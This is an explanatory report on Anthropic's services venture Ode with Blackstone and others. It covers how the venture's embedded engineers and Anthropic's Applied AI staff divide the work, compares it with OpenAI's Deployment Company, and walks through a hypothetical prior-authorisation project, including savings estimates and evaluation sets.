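# Embedded Applied AI engineers in Anthropic's services venture with Blackstone and Goldman Sachs

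## What was announced, and what is an embedded engineer?

Ode with Anthropic is a company that builds AI systems for mid-sized businesses by sending engineers to work among their staff. Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced it in May 2026 with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. It was named Ode on 15 July, and before then the press called it "the venture". Its engineers build mainly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and work with Anthropic's Applied AI team, whose engineers help customers use Claude.

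Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' returns against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic sells Claude, a family of models that read and write text and computer code, both inside finished applications, such as a chatbot and a coding agent, and on its own for use in other people's software.

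A business that wants Claude can subscribe to the applications or buy access through a programming interface (API). With API access, the business's own programmers write software that sends text to Claude and uses the reply, and Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses paying by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Many of them buy through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Applied AI helps some startups and large enterprises fit Claude into their existing systems, as ITHome's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* reported from the S-1. Other customers have to work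 out for themselves, or with a hired firm, what to use the model for and how to connect it to their records.

### The announcement of 4 May

Anthropic set out the plan in *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026). Its Applied AI engineers would work with the new company's engineering team to find where Claude would help a customer most, build systems for that customer, and provide long-term support.

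The engineers are supposed to start by working out which of a company's processes would gain from AI. A community bank that has heard it ought to be using AI may have no idea, unlike a company buying an accounting package, which already knows what it needs the software for. In Anthropic's example of a group of physician practices, the engineers begin by sitting down with clinicians and IT staff.

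Anthropic gave community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of intended customers. It said such companies could benefit from AI but lack the people to build and run advanced systems themselves. The largest enterprises already have help from the consulting and technology firms in Anthropic's Claude Partner Network. Neither Anthropic's post nor the joint release, which the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC (2026) also published, gives a numerical definition of "mid-sized". The first customers were to be a mix of independent businesses and the investors' portfolio companies, which the investment firms own wholly or in part.

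The partners also wrote that Claude's abilities change from month to month and sometimes from week to week, so a system built on it has to change too. They argued that engineers in close touch with Anthropic's research and product teams would be better placed to keep such a system current, which is relevant to the long-term support.

Anthropic and its partners offered no figures for the staff shortage, and all of them stand to gain if customers believe in it. People outside the deal describe a similar problem. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, says in Fore's *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026) that companies buy powerful models and then struggle to connect them to their own data, systems and ways of working. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, a Barron's article from November 2026, cites a July 2025 MIT report in which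 95% of companies had seen no return on their AI investments, which researchers attributed to implementation. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is best read as describing mid-2025.

The new company is a standalone entity with about $1.5 billion of committed capital. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for that figure. Besides the four founding firms, the company's backers are Apollo, General Atlantic, GIC, Leonard Green and Sequoia Capital.

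### The forward deployed engineer

Marc Nachmann, who heads asset and wealth management at Goldman Sachs, said in the joint release that the new company would be "democratizing access to forward-deployed engineers". A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) works for a supplier but is placed inside a customer's organisation to build systems for it. Albergotti (2025), in *The new hot job in AI*, describes FDEs as looking for ways to improve how a single customer's business runs, whereas ordinary software engineers build a product that many companies will use.

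The title "forward deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, an American data-software company with roots in defence and intelligence work. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates the title to about two decades ago, while Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave the new name to its solutions and integration engineers, who had had low status. People may have done the work for some years before the title came into general use. The first forward deployed engineer was Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, according to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's chief architect Akshay Krishnaswamy on forward deployed engineering and AI* (2025). The military phrase was almost literal at first, since Palantir's early employees often worked at forward operating bases and on ships.

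*Reflections on Palantir* is an essay by a former FDE who joined the company in 2015, stayed eight years and still held its shares when writing. It describes two groups of engineers. FDEs typically spent three or four days a week at the customer's offices, while product engineers worked from Palantir's own offices and rarely met a customer.

In the first posting, the essayist worked four days a week for a year in Airbus's factory in Toulouse. Airbus's chief executive wanted to build the A350 airliner faster. The Palantir engineers brought work orders, missing parts and quality problems into one interface, where factory staff could see what other teams were doing and look up how someone had dealt with a similar fault before. The essayist credits this software with helping to quadruple the pace of production, but this is a participant's estimate, and the software's effect is hard to separate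 from that of whatever else Airbus was doing at the time.

Palantir's engineers in Toulouse only had to write software that suited Airbus. The product engineers were responsible for making it general. FDEs kept having to import data from the same few systems by hand, so the product engineers built a tool to do it. They also built tools for drawing charts and putting together small web applications. These tools grew into Foundry, the platform that by 2024 brought in more than half of Palantir's revenue.

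The economics depend on that second step. An engineer at a customer's site is expensive, and a firm that sells only engineers' time has to hire more of them to grow. Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, was 80% in 2023, compared with 32% at the consulting firm Accenture. The essayist attributes the difference to the product Palantir developed from its fieldwork.

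Palantir employed both groups of engineers and owned the product, whereas Ode's engineers work for a separate company from Anthropic, which makes the model. What they learn at a customer's site therefore has to pass between two firms before it can change Claude. The partners' promise of close coordination with Anthropic's product teams is meant to address this.

### Sales engineers, consultants and contractors

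A sales engineer shows prospective customers that a product works and answers their technical questions before a deal closes. Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, objects to treating the forward deployed engineer (FDE) as a glorified sales engineer. He told TBPN Digest that Palantir's engineers in the field are expected to spend their evenings talking with product teams and return to the customer two days later with a new version, so that work in the field determines what the company builds. In practice, the two roles overlap. Palantir's early FDEs sold the product as well as developing it, according to Mint, and Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer* job advertisement is listed under "Sales".

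Consultants, like FDEs, sit with a client's staff and study how the business runs. Strategy consultants then present a recommendation and largely leave the client to carry it out. Fourth Age argues that an FDE has to turn the recommendation into working software and adapt when problems arise.

Contractors usually build software to a list of requirements that the customer has drawn up beforehand, while an FDE may start without one. The sample starting points in Palantir's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* advertisement are open questions, such as why an airline is delaying so many flights. The pace can also differ. The Palantir essay describes contractors installing standard business software on multi-year schedules, while Palantir's teams of four or five people put something usable in front of the customer within a week or two.

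These distinctions come mostly from people with a stake in them. Fourth Age sells services to Palantir's customers, and it admits that it and many similar firms call their consultants FDEs by default. A customer therefore learns little from the title, and would learn more by asking who decides what to build and who is accountable for whether it works.

The FDE title has nevertheless spread quickly. Fore, citing the labour-data firm Lightcast, reports that FDE job postings rose more than 1,000% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, while technology postings as a whole grew 13%. The increase is so large partly because there were few FDE postings before. Anthropic has since added a variant with the same initials, the "frontier deployed engineer". ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* describes the programme behind it, which trains engineers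 employed by other firms, so an "FDE" with an Anthropic credential may not work for Anthropic or Ode.

### Two senses of "embedded"

Writers on Ode use "embedded" for two different placements. In the joint release, the partners describe Anthropic's own people as "embedded directly within its team", meaning the new company's team. An Applied AI engineer embedded in this sense works daily with Ode's engineers and might never visit a customer.

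Most press accounts use "embedded" in the other sense, to describe engineers working inside a customer's business. Financial Express' *What is Ode with Anthropic?* describes Ode placing experienced engineers in client organisations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* describes small teams of senior engineers going into a business to find uses for AI and build the systems. An engineer embedded in this sense might spend months with a hospital group without ever having worked for Anthropic.

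On the day of the announcement, Lichtenberg conflated Anthropic's engineers with the venture's own, reporting that the venture would embed Anthropic's engineers in the core operations of mid-sized businesses. That may happen on some projects, since Anthropic wrote that Applied AI staff would develop systems alongside the company's engineers. But a customer of Ode does not necessarily get an Anthropic employee on its premises.

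Anthropic also has its own FDEs, who work independently of Ode. They belong to Applied AI and, according to the job advertisement, embed with Anthropic's "most strategic customers". In November 2026, Barron's estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI had about 800 FDEs between them, based on LinkedIn profiles and the two companies' recent deals for firms that supply such engineers. The total therefore probably includes employees of affiliated companies such as Ode as well as the laboratories' own.

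### From May to August 2026

The company took shape in under four months:

- **4 May:** Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announce the venture.
- **21 May:** The venture announces its purchase of Fractional AI, an AI engineering firm in San Francisco that dates from 2024.
- **15 July:** The venture becomes Ode with Anthropic. Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, two of Fractional AI's founders, lead it as chief executive and chief technology officer.
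- **20 August:** Ode announces its purchase of Casper Studios, another AI services firm.

The venture bought Fractional AI on undisclosed terms. It announced the acquisition in Business Wire's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic*, where it called Fractional AI's team its "founding operational centerpiece". Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026), both from 21 May, also identify the venture as the buyer. Enterprise DNA's *Ode Launches* incorrectly names Anthropic. The July release from Hellman & Friedman (2026) may have encouraged the mistake, because it gives the month of the purchase but doesn't name the buyer.

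The buyer's identity matters because it affects who does the work. Fractional AI's engineers joined the venture, not Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg reported that the firm would end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal. There is no similar disagreement about who bought Casper Studios in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Ode Acquires Casper Studios to Expand Corporate AI Deployments* attributes the news to Ode's own press release, and Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised Casper Studios, also names Ode as the buyer.

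## How is the work divided between Anthropic's staff and the venture's own team?

Ode's own engineers carry out its projects, and engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI team work on them too. The partners described this arrangement three times between May and July 2026, in different words each time, but never said how many people or hours each side contributes.

In their joint release of 4 May, the partners wrote that the new firm would have Anthropic "engineering and partnership resources" within its team (Blackstone, 2026). They did not explain what "partnership resources" meant. At software companies, partnership staff usually manage relations with other firms that sell or install the product, so Anthropic may be lending Ode some people who don't write code.

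Anthropic wrote in its own post that day that its Applied AI engineers take part in every stage of a project. In the example of the physician practices, however, the venture's engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff, and Applied AI is not mentioned. Customers may therefore deal mostly with Ode's people, though a single invented example is weak evidence for that.

When the venture bought Fractional AI on 21 May, it said in the Business Wire release that the firm's engineers would work with Applied AI "from day one", which suggests two organisations cooperating. In Hellman & Friedman's July release, the partners wrote that the Fractional AI team, "alongside engineers from Anthropic", forms Ode's operational core. That sounds more like a single mixed team. Both could be accurate if some Anthropic engineers work with Ode full time and others help when asked.

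Anthropic could have hired all the engineers itself, but under the venture other firms pay for much of the large workforce that this labour-intensive work needs. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in the joint release that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". Luke Morison, an analyst at the investment bank Canaccord Genuity, told Barron's that ventures of this kind let AI laboratories build capacity with outside capital, and that the investors also supply customers.

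### Who leads each side

Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer, held the same posts at Fractional AI, which they founded with Travis May. According to SiliconANGLE, all three had earlier worked at LiveRamp, a company that connects data from different sources. The July release lists no role for May at Ode.

Both lead investment firms had already used Fractional AI as a supplier. Rodney Zemmel, who heads Blackstone's operating team, said in the acquisition release that the relationship grew out of Fractional AI's work across Blackstone's portfolio. Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, also mentioned its success in his firm's portfolio. Ode's two top managers therefore came from a firm its investors had used, not from Anthropic.

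Garvan Doyle speaks for Anthropic in the releases. In May the venture described Doyle as a leader in the Applied AI organisation, and in July as Anthropic's head of forward deployed engineering for the Americas. Neither release lists a position for Doyle at Ode.

In July, Doyle described Ode as an addition to Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of partners". Anthropic had said in May that the new company would join the Claude Partner Network, so Ode has the same formal status as Accenture or Deloitte, although Anthropic helped found it and invested in it. Doyle's title suggests that Anthropic's engineers still report to managers at Anthropic while they work on Ode's projects. The partners have not confirmed this, or said who decides when an Anthropic engineer and an Ode engineer disagree about a design.

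### An Ode pod

Ode's basic working unit is a team of two to five engineers and a product manager that builds an AI product for a client, according to the job advertisement Ode with Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer*. Press accounts call such a team a pod. A product manager decides what a product should do and the order in which engineers build its parts. A staff engineer is a senior engineer who leads through technical work and usually doesn't manage anyone.

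Ode is advertising for a staff engineer to set the pod's technical direction and write much of the code. It wants at least eight years' experience and is looking for former founders or engineering leaders who would like to return to programming. It expects them to spend roughly 75% of their time coding and 25% talking through problems and trade-offs with clients, often with the client's chief technology officer.

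These proportions differ considerably from the older pattern at Palantir, where FDEs spent most of the week with the customer. Ode asks for four days a week in person, in San Francisco or New York, with Fridays remote. It doesn't say whether the in-person days are at its own offices or a client's. Since only a quarter of the time goes to clients, most of those days seem more likely to be at Ode's offices.

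Practice probably varies by customer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an August Wall Street Journal report that Ode's engineers sit in three-person pods at Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. According to the same report, Ode engineers at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, are mapping how auditors work so that AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) can take on parts of that work. This mapping is hard to do without spending a lot of time with the auditors. The 75/25 split also applies to only one job, and a pod's product manager may well spend more time with the client than its staff engineer does.

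A typical Ode engineer ships two or three products a year, according to the advertisement, or one every four to six months if they work on one at a time. Ode warns applicants that they won't have a year to polish a single system.

Ode's job advertisement lists engineers and a product manager in the pod, but no one from Anthropic. It mentions Anthropic's Applied AI and Product teams separately, as groups Ode works closely with. By this description, the pod consults Anthropic's engineers, which is a more distant relationship than the "operational core" in the July release. The advertisement is probably the better guide to an ordinary week, because an applicant would soon find out if it were wrong. But it covers only one role and may omit arrangements on some projects.

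How much a pod needs Anthropic also depends on how good its own engineers are. The partners wrote in July that many of Ode's employees are former technical founders, and that most hold advanced degrees and have a decade or more of experience. Zemmel made the same point in PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026), saying, "It's not like a bunch of kids who just learned AI." These descriptions come from a seller and one of its owners, but if they are right, a pod can design and build most of a system on its own and would turn to Anthropic mainly with questions about Claude.

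Choosing a model matters, Siegel said in remarks reported by The Next Web, but it is "not where the majority of calories are spent". Most of the effort goes into the system around the model, such as the software that fetches a customer's records and the tests that check the output. Ode's engineers do this work, and knowing how Anthropic trained Claude would not help much with most of it.

### The projects Anthropic keeps for itself

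Anthropic still places its own FDEs with its "most strategic customers". In July, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's internal team will keep to "strategic and mission-aligned deployments" and will not compete with Ode commercially, according to MarketScale's *Anthropic and Blackstone's $1.5B joint venture Ode*. Financial Express similarly reports that Anthropic keeps "some" mission-aligned deployments in-house.

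Neither outlet defines "mission-aligned" or names a project that Anthropic has kept. Anthropic's stated purpose concerns the responsible development of advanced AI, so "mission-aligned" might cover work for governments, scientific institutions or charities. "Strategic" might mean a very large account, or a customer whose problem would test a new Claude ability. These readings are guesses, and the terms are vague enough for Anthropic to keep almost any project it wants.

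The largest enterprises generally go to partner firms and mid-sized companies to Ode, but the groups overlap. A global bank could be one of Anthropic's strategic customers while also employing Accenture. According to MarketScale, Ode looks for a company whose chief executive ranks AI among the top one or two priorities, which does not depend on size. The promise not to compete is a statement of intent, and the partners have published no rule for deciding who gets a customer that both Anthropic and Ode could serve.

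Ode's projects and Anthropic's strategic customers also draw on the same Applied AI team. If both need an experienced Claude engineer in the same month, the strategic customers would seem to have the stronger claim, since Anthropic serves them directly and picked them for their importance. A regional health system that hires Ode partly for its connection to Anthropic has no published assurance of how much of the team's time it will get.

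### What Anthropic's engineers can add

An outside firm cannot easily get regular contact with the people who make Claude, though a capable one can buy API access, read the public documentation and build a good system. The partners have documented some of this contact, and other advantages can reasonably be inferred from it.

The sources describe coordination with Anthropic's research and product teams only as a plan. The joint release is the only source for contact with the researchers, because Ode's advertisement mentions the Applied AI and Product teams but not research.

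Such contact could save a pod from wasted work. Suppose Claude loses track of details in very long contracts, and a pod is about to spend a month writing software that splits the contracts and combines the answers. If the product team expects the next version to handle long contracts well, the pod can wait or build something simpler. A firm without that contact might finish its workaround just before the new version makes it unnecessary. The partners have not said whether Ode's engineers hear about new versions before other customers do.

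Applied AI engineers probably know how Claude behaves better than Ode's engineers do, though this is an inference from the fact that they see the model at work in many companies. They have probably seen failures that a pod is encountering for the first time. For instance, they may know that a certain way of wording instructions makes Claude skip steps in a long checklist. This help was probably most valuable at the start, because Fractional AI had been a partner of OpenAI until then. The advantage should shrink as Ode's engineers gain experience with Claude.

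In the May release, Doyle, Anthropic's representative, said that bringing AI into a business takes "engineering judgment" and credited Fractional AI with having assembled a team that had it. A press release about an acquisition naturally flatters the firm being bought, but Doyle still placed the scarce skill on the venture's side, which offers little support for the idea that Anthropic supplies the expertise.

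It is also an inference that the pod has a private route for reporting faults to Anthropic. For example, a system that reads doctors' notes and assigns billing codes might begin to leave out secondary diagnoses after a change of model. The pod would first check its own software and the connector to the records database. If both worked as before, it could write a few fictional notes that reproduced the fault, with no patient data in them, and send them to Applied AI. Applied AI could then ask the product team whether the change was known and whether a fix or a workaround existed. An ordinary customer can report a fault too, but may wait longer for an answer and will rarely speak to anyone who worked on the model.

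None of the releases describes such a procedure or any priority for Ode's reports. Claude has a very large number of users, and changing the model to help one community bank could make results worse for others. Anthropic would have good reason to offer the bank's pod a workaround instead. What Anthropic learns from Ode's customers depends on the rules for their data.

These advantages apply only to Claude. Ode builds on Anthropic's models where it can and on rivals' models where it has to, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's engineers have no inside knowledge of the rivals' models. Their employer also earns money when customers use Claude, so a customer choosing between two models should get the comparison from Ode's engineers, preferably with test results.

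### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI divided similar work differently. In May 2026 it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which also sends FDEs into businesses. OpenAI says it owns a majority of the company and controls it. The investment firm TPG leads the outside partners, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The 19 partners include Goldman Sachs, also a founding investor in Ode.

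The OpenAI Deployment Company, like Ode, built up its staff through acquisitions. About 150 engineers and deployment specialists came from the consulting firm Tomoro, according to *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026) by Cooley, OpenAI's law firm. Buying the deployment firm Northslope brought the total to hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Axios also reported that the company began with $4 billion to fund acquisitions, compared with the $1.5 billion committed to Ode.

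Projects at the Deployment Company begin much like those at Ode. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Confirms Deployment Company Launch With More Than $4 Billion Backing*, the engineers first work out where AI would create the most value, then choose a few workflows with the customer's leaders. They then design, build, test and deploy systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools.

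The clearest difference is who controls the company. A majority owner can normally appoint the managers, set priorities and settle disputes about staff. If the Deployment Company's engineers needed help from OpenAI's researchers, the same management could give orders to both. OpenAI says its control benefits customers by giving them "a unified experience".

The partners call Ode a standalone company, and they do not say in their releases that Anthropic controls it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic and the two lead investment firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, were each putting in $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million. That makes Anthropic's contribution a fifth of the $1.5 billion. Ownership may not match these proportions, since a founder may receive shares in return for technology, staff or the use of its name. The partners have not published the shareholdings or voting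 rights.

If no single partner has control, Anthropic and Ode have to agree on how to use Anthropic's engineers. That gives Ode's managers more freedom, for example to pick a rival's model when it suits a client better. It also leaves Ode more exposed, because Anthropic could reassign its engineers unless a contract prevents it. Even without a majority, Anthropic would still have considerable influence because it supplies the main model and some of the staff.

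### Terms that the partners have not disclosed

Anthropic and Ode have not said how many Anthropic engineers work on Ode's projects. Anthropic does not publish its number of forward-deployed engineers, and it did not respond when Barron's asked about an estimate. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Ode's team at about 160 people but does not say whether that includes Anthropic employees. The number matters because five Anthropic engineers could do little more than support a team that size, while fifty would make Ode close to a joint workforce.

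The length of the assignments is also unknown. Anthropic might keep engineers at Ode indefinitely, or lend them for the first year while the pods learn to work with Claude. Anthropic promised that its engineers would help support customers over the long term, so a customer that expects to run a system for five years has reason to ask how long they will stay.

The partners also have not said who pays the Anthropic engineers. If Anthropic does, it is subsidising Ode's projects, presumably to sell more use of Claude. If Ode does, it will probably pass the cost on in its fees, and pods will have a reason to call on Anthropic sparingly. Who pays may also affect whose instructions an engineer follows when the cheapest design for the customer uses less of the model.

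For a customer, the most important of these gaps is probably who is responsible for failures. If the billing system in the earlier example leaves out a diagnosis, the cause might be Ode's software, the customer's own records, Claude, or a design that an Anthropic engineer recommended. A customer that signs a contract with Ode would normally complain to Ode, which would then have to recover any share of the loss from Anthropic under whatever terms the two have agreed. The partners have not published those terms.

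Anthropic made its S-1 public in October 2026. In the summary of risks, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic warned that its models may take harmful actions and that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". The quoted passages concern Anthropic's business as a whole and set no terms for Ode, but they show that Anthropic relies partly on contracts to limit what it would owe if Claude caused harm. A company hiring Ode would therefore want its own contract to state who pays if the model is at fault, and whether that changes when an Anthropic engineer helped build the system.

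## How does a project get from finding a use to a working system?

Ode has not published a full account of any of its projects. Its job advertisements describe parts of its method, and Fractional AI wrote about its own practice in more detail before the venture bought it. Fractional AI's founders now run Ode, so those earlier accounts are probably a fair guide to how Ode's pods work. This section fills the remaining gaps with general engineering practice, which Ode may not always follow.

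| Step | Evidence that Ode works this way |
|---|---|
| Observe the work | Anthropic's announcement and Ode's job advertisements |
| List possible uses | Ode's job advertisements, in outline |
| Choose one | Fractional AI's accounts |
| Collect real cases into an evaluation set | Ode's job advertisements in outline, Fractional AI's accounts in detail |
| Build the system | Fractional AI's accounts |
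| Test it | Ode's job advertisements in outline, Fractional AI's accounts in detail |
| Run it with a few users | None; this is general engineering practice |
| Release it widely | Ode's job advertisements, in outline |

In practice the steps overlap. Fractional AI's engineers build a rough version of the system before they finish collecting test cases, and they keep learning about the customer's work until the end.

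This section follows an example Anthropic described in May, an imagined group of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding, prior authorisations and compliance reviews. Anthropic's example ends with the first meetings, so the later steps here are hypothetical, and all the numbers are invented.

### Observing the work

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval before a treatment. For example, when a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's knee, a clerk checks whether the patient's insurer requires approval first, finds its criteria, searches the patient's record for evidence that the patient meets them, fills in a form and sends it. The insurer approves the scan, refuses it or asks for more information. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), requirements and timelines vary between insurers, so staff often have to prepare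 each request individually.

The engineers sit beside the clerks, write down and time each step, and note which computer systems the clerks open. The group has to make the clerks available for some of their working hours. It also has to decide whether outsiders may see patient records or only copies with the names removed.

At Ode, the product manager is the customer's main contact during this work. Customers arrive with "ambitious, often fuzzy goals", according to Ode with Anthropic's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Product Manager*. The product manager turns these goals into a clear problem statement and agrees with the customer on what would count as success. For example, "use AI to cut paperwork" might become "halve the staff time that each prior authorisation takes, without increasing refusals".

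A common mistake is to learn the process only from managers. *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide by OpenAI and Fractional AI whose listed contributors include Siegel, points out that the leaders who start a project understand its business value but don't need to know the details of the process. In the guide, engineers interview the people who do the task. In the physician group, a clerk may know that one insurer refuses knee scans unless the request gives the dates of earlier physiotherapy, even though the form has no box for them. Engineers who never speak to that clerk could build a system that fills in every box correctly and still has requests refused.

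### Listing the uses and choosing one

After watching for a week or two, the team might list four possible uses: drafting visit notes, assigning billing codes, preparing prior authorisations and checking records for compliance. Ode's product managers also join conversations while a project is still a vague idea, and sketch possible solutions with the customer.

Fractional AI advised looking for work that people already do by hand. *Your Questions on Building with AI* (Chang), a set of answers from the firm about a project for the data-integration company Airbyte, suggests asking whether a real manual workflow exists, whether it suits what a language model can do, and whether it is valuable enough. An existing workflow also gives the engineers past cases to test against and a current cost to improve on.

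Prior authorisation meets these criteria well. It consists mostly of reading and writing, the group does a great deal of it, and a clerk can check each draft before it goes to the insurer. Visit notes may take up more of the doctors' time, but a mistake in a note can affect later treatment, and only the doctor who saw the patient can reliably spot it.

Both sides of the partnership advise customers to start with one use. In Snowflake's *Trust is the bottleneck, not the model*, Cat De Jong, who leads Applied AI at Anthropic, recommends that a company choose a single workflow that crosses several teams and give it one owner. Fractional AI encouraged clients to put one high-impact project into use quickly, according to Just Curious' *From Pilot to Production*, an interview with Taylor. The physician group would have to name that owner, who needs enough authority to settle disputes between the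 clinics, the billing office and IT.

Ode's product managers may choose the wrong use because Ode also expects them to "help create demand" and to spot chances to sell more work. They therefore have some reason to favour a use that leads to further projects. A customer can guard against this by asking for the estimate behind each candidate use, including those the team rejected.

De Jong and Taylor disagree somewhat about how much work a customer should do on its data before a project starts. De Jong thinks data is the main difficulty now that everyone can buy a good model, and wants access and governance in place first. Taylor told Just Curious that the most common mistake is to overinvest in "data readiness" before knowing what the data is for, since the engineers will probably still have to create a new set of correct answers for each use. Each view suits a commercial interest, since Snowflake,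 which published De Jong's interview, sells data systems and Taylor sells projects. The two views are compatible for the physician group. Claude has to be able to read the patient records and the insurers' criteria, and someone has to decide who may see what, but the group doesn't need to clean up unrelated data such as payroll first.

### Estimating the saving

Before building anything, the team can estimate what the chosen use would be worth. If the group sends 60,000 requests a year and each takes a clerk 20 minutes, the work takes 20,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

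Now suppose Claude drafts every request, a clerk reviews each draft for 5 minutes, and 70% of the drafts are usable after that review. The clerks redo the other 30% from the beginning, at 20 minutes each:

- Reviewing 60,000 drafts at 5 minutes each takes 5,000 hours.
- Redoing 18,000 requests at 20 minutes each takes 6,000 hours.

The work then takes 11,000 hours and saves 9,000. The saving depends heavily on the share of usable drafts:

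| Usable drafts | Hours reviewing | Hours redoing | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| 70% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 18,000 | 23,000 | −3,000 |

At 25% the saving vanishes, because the time clerks spend reviewing bad drafts cancels out the time they save on good ones. The break-even share is the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand, here 5/20. If review took 10 minutes, the group would need 50% of drafts to be usable to break even, and 70% would save only 4,000 hours. Making drafts quicker to check can therefore save as much time as making them better.

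The sum's most important omission is the cost of errors that the reviewer misses. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an imaginary company that checks a million expense receipts a year, 5% of which need an audit. Its existing process costs $380,000: $200,000 for checking, $135,000 for audits and $45,000 in losses from receipts that should have been audited but weren't. An early AI version cut the cost of checking to about $10,000. But in a small test it missed one in eight of the receipts that needed an audit and flagged one in twelve of those that didn't. At those rates, the company would pay about $63,000 a year more overall than before.

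The same could happen to the physician group. Suppose 2% of the 42,000 usable drafts contain an error that the clerk misses and that leads the insurer to refuse the request. If each refusal takes four hours of phone calls and resubmission, the 840 refusals take 3,360 hours, more than a third of the time saved. Clerks working by hand make mistakes too, so only the additional errors should count against Claude. Hours also don't measure the harm to a patient who waits another three weeks for a scan.

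The calculation also leaves out Ode's fee, the charge for tokens and the cost of maintaining the system, all of which reduce the net saving. On the other hand, it understates the saving by treating a rejected draft as worthless, when a clerk could often reuse half of it. The 9,000 hours may also be spread across many clinics a few minutes at a time, which relieves the staff but doesn't reduce the wage bill unless the group reorganises the work.

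Even so, a rough estimate gives the project something to test. Ode says in its job advertisements that it designs systems around "testable hypotheses", but gives no example. For the physician group, one hypothesis could be that at least 70% of drafts will be usable after five minutes' review, and another that refusals will not rise. Taylor told Just Curious that a team that waits until week 12 to decide how to measure success has wasted 11 weeks.

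### Collecting cases into an evaluation set

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases with known good answers. For prior authorisation, each case would contain the doctor's order, the relevant parts of the patient's record, the insurer's criteria and a request that an experienced clerk considers correct. The engineers can run every new version of the system on the same cases to see whether it has improved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams without such a set tend to find faults only once the system is in use, where fixing one fault creates others.

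Customers rarely have this material ready. The physician group has thousands of old requests, but nobody has marked which were good. OpenAI's guide describes how Fractional AI deals with the problem:

1. The engineers gather real inputs, even if nobody has labelled them.
2. They quickly build a crude version of the system, often just a description of the task and one call to a model.
3. They run the inputs through it to get draft answers.
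4. The customer's experts correct the drafts, and the corrected versions become the known good answers.
5. The engineers ask the experts why they made each correction, and use the reasons to write better instructions and further tests.

The experts have other jobs, so their time is usually the scarcest resource. For that reason, the guide recommends starting with a small set that covers many kinds of case. To choose what to label next, it suggests that the engineers run the same inputs several times, preferably through different models, and send the experts the ones where the answers differ. If a weak model and a strong one give the same answer, the case is probably easy.

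Correcting drafts is faster than writing answers from scratch, but a tired clerk may accept a plausible draft that they would never have written, a risk the guide doesn't discuss. To check for this, the team could have a second clerk answer some of the cases without seeing the drafts, then compare the two clerks' answers.

The insurers' past decisions are a poor source of correct answers, because an insurer may have approved a careless request or refused a complete one. Fractional AI had a milder version of this problem at Airbyte, which makes software that copies data between systems. Chang recounts that the engineers compared the AI's output with existing integrations that worked well, but the AI could choose a different name for something without being wrong.

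The set also has to include awkward cases, such as missing test results, a patient who has just changed insurer, or two notes that contradict each other. If the engineers pick only tidy requests, the test will overstate how well the system works. They should also keep the test cases apart from any examples they put into Claude's instructions, because Claude will do better on a case whose answer is in its instructions than on a new one.

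Ode with Anthropic describes its data sets as "durable" but doesn't explain the word. If the sets remain usable after the first release, engineers could use them to retest the system whenever the model changes.

### Building the system

The engineers build the working system from the crude version that produced the drafts. They improve the instructions to Claude, the connectors to other systems, the automatic checks and the screen where a person reviews the result.

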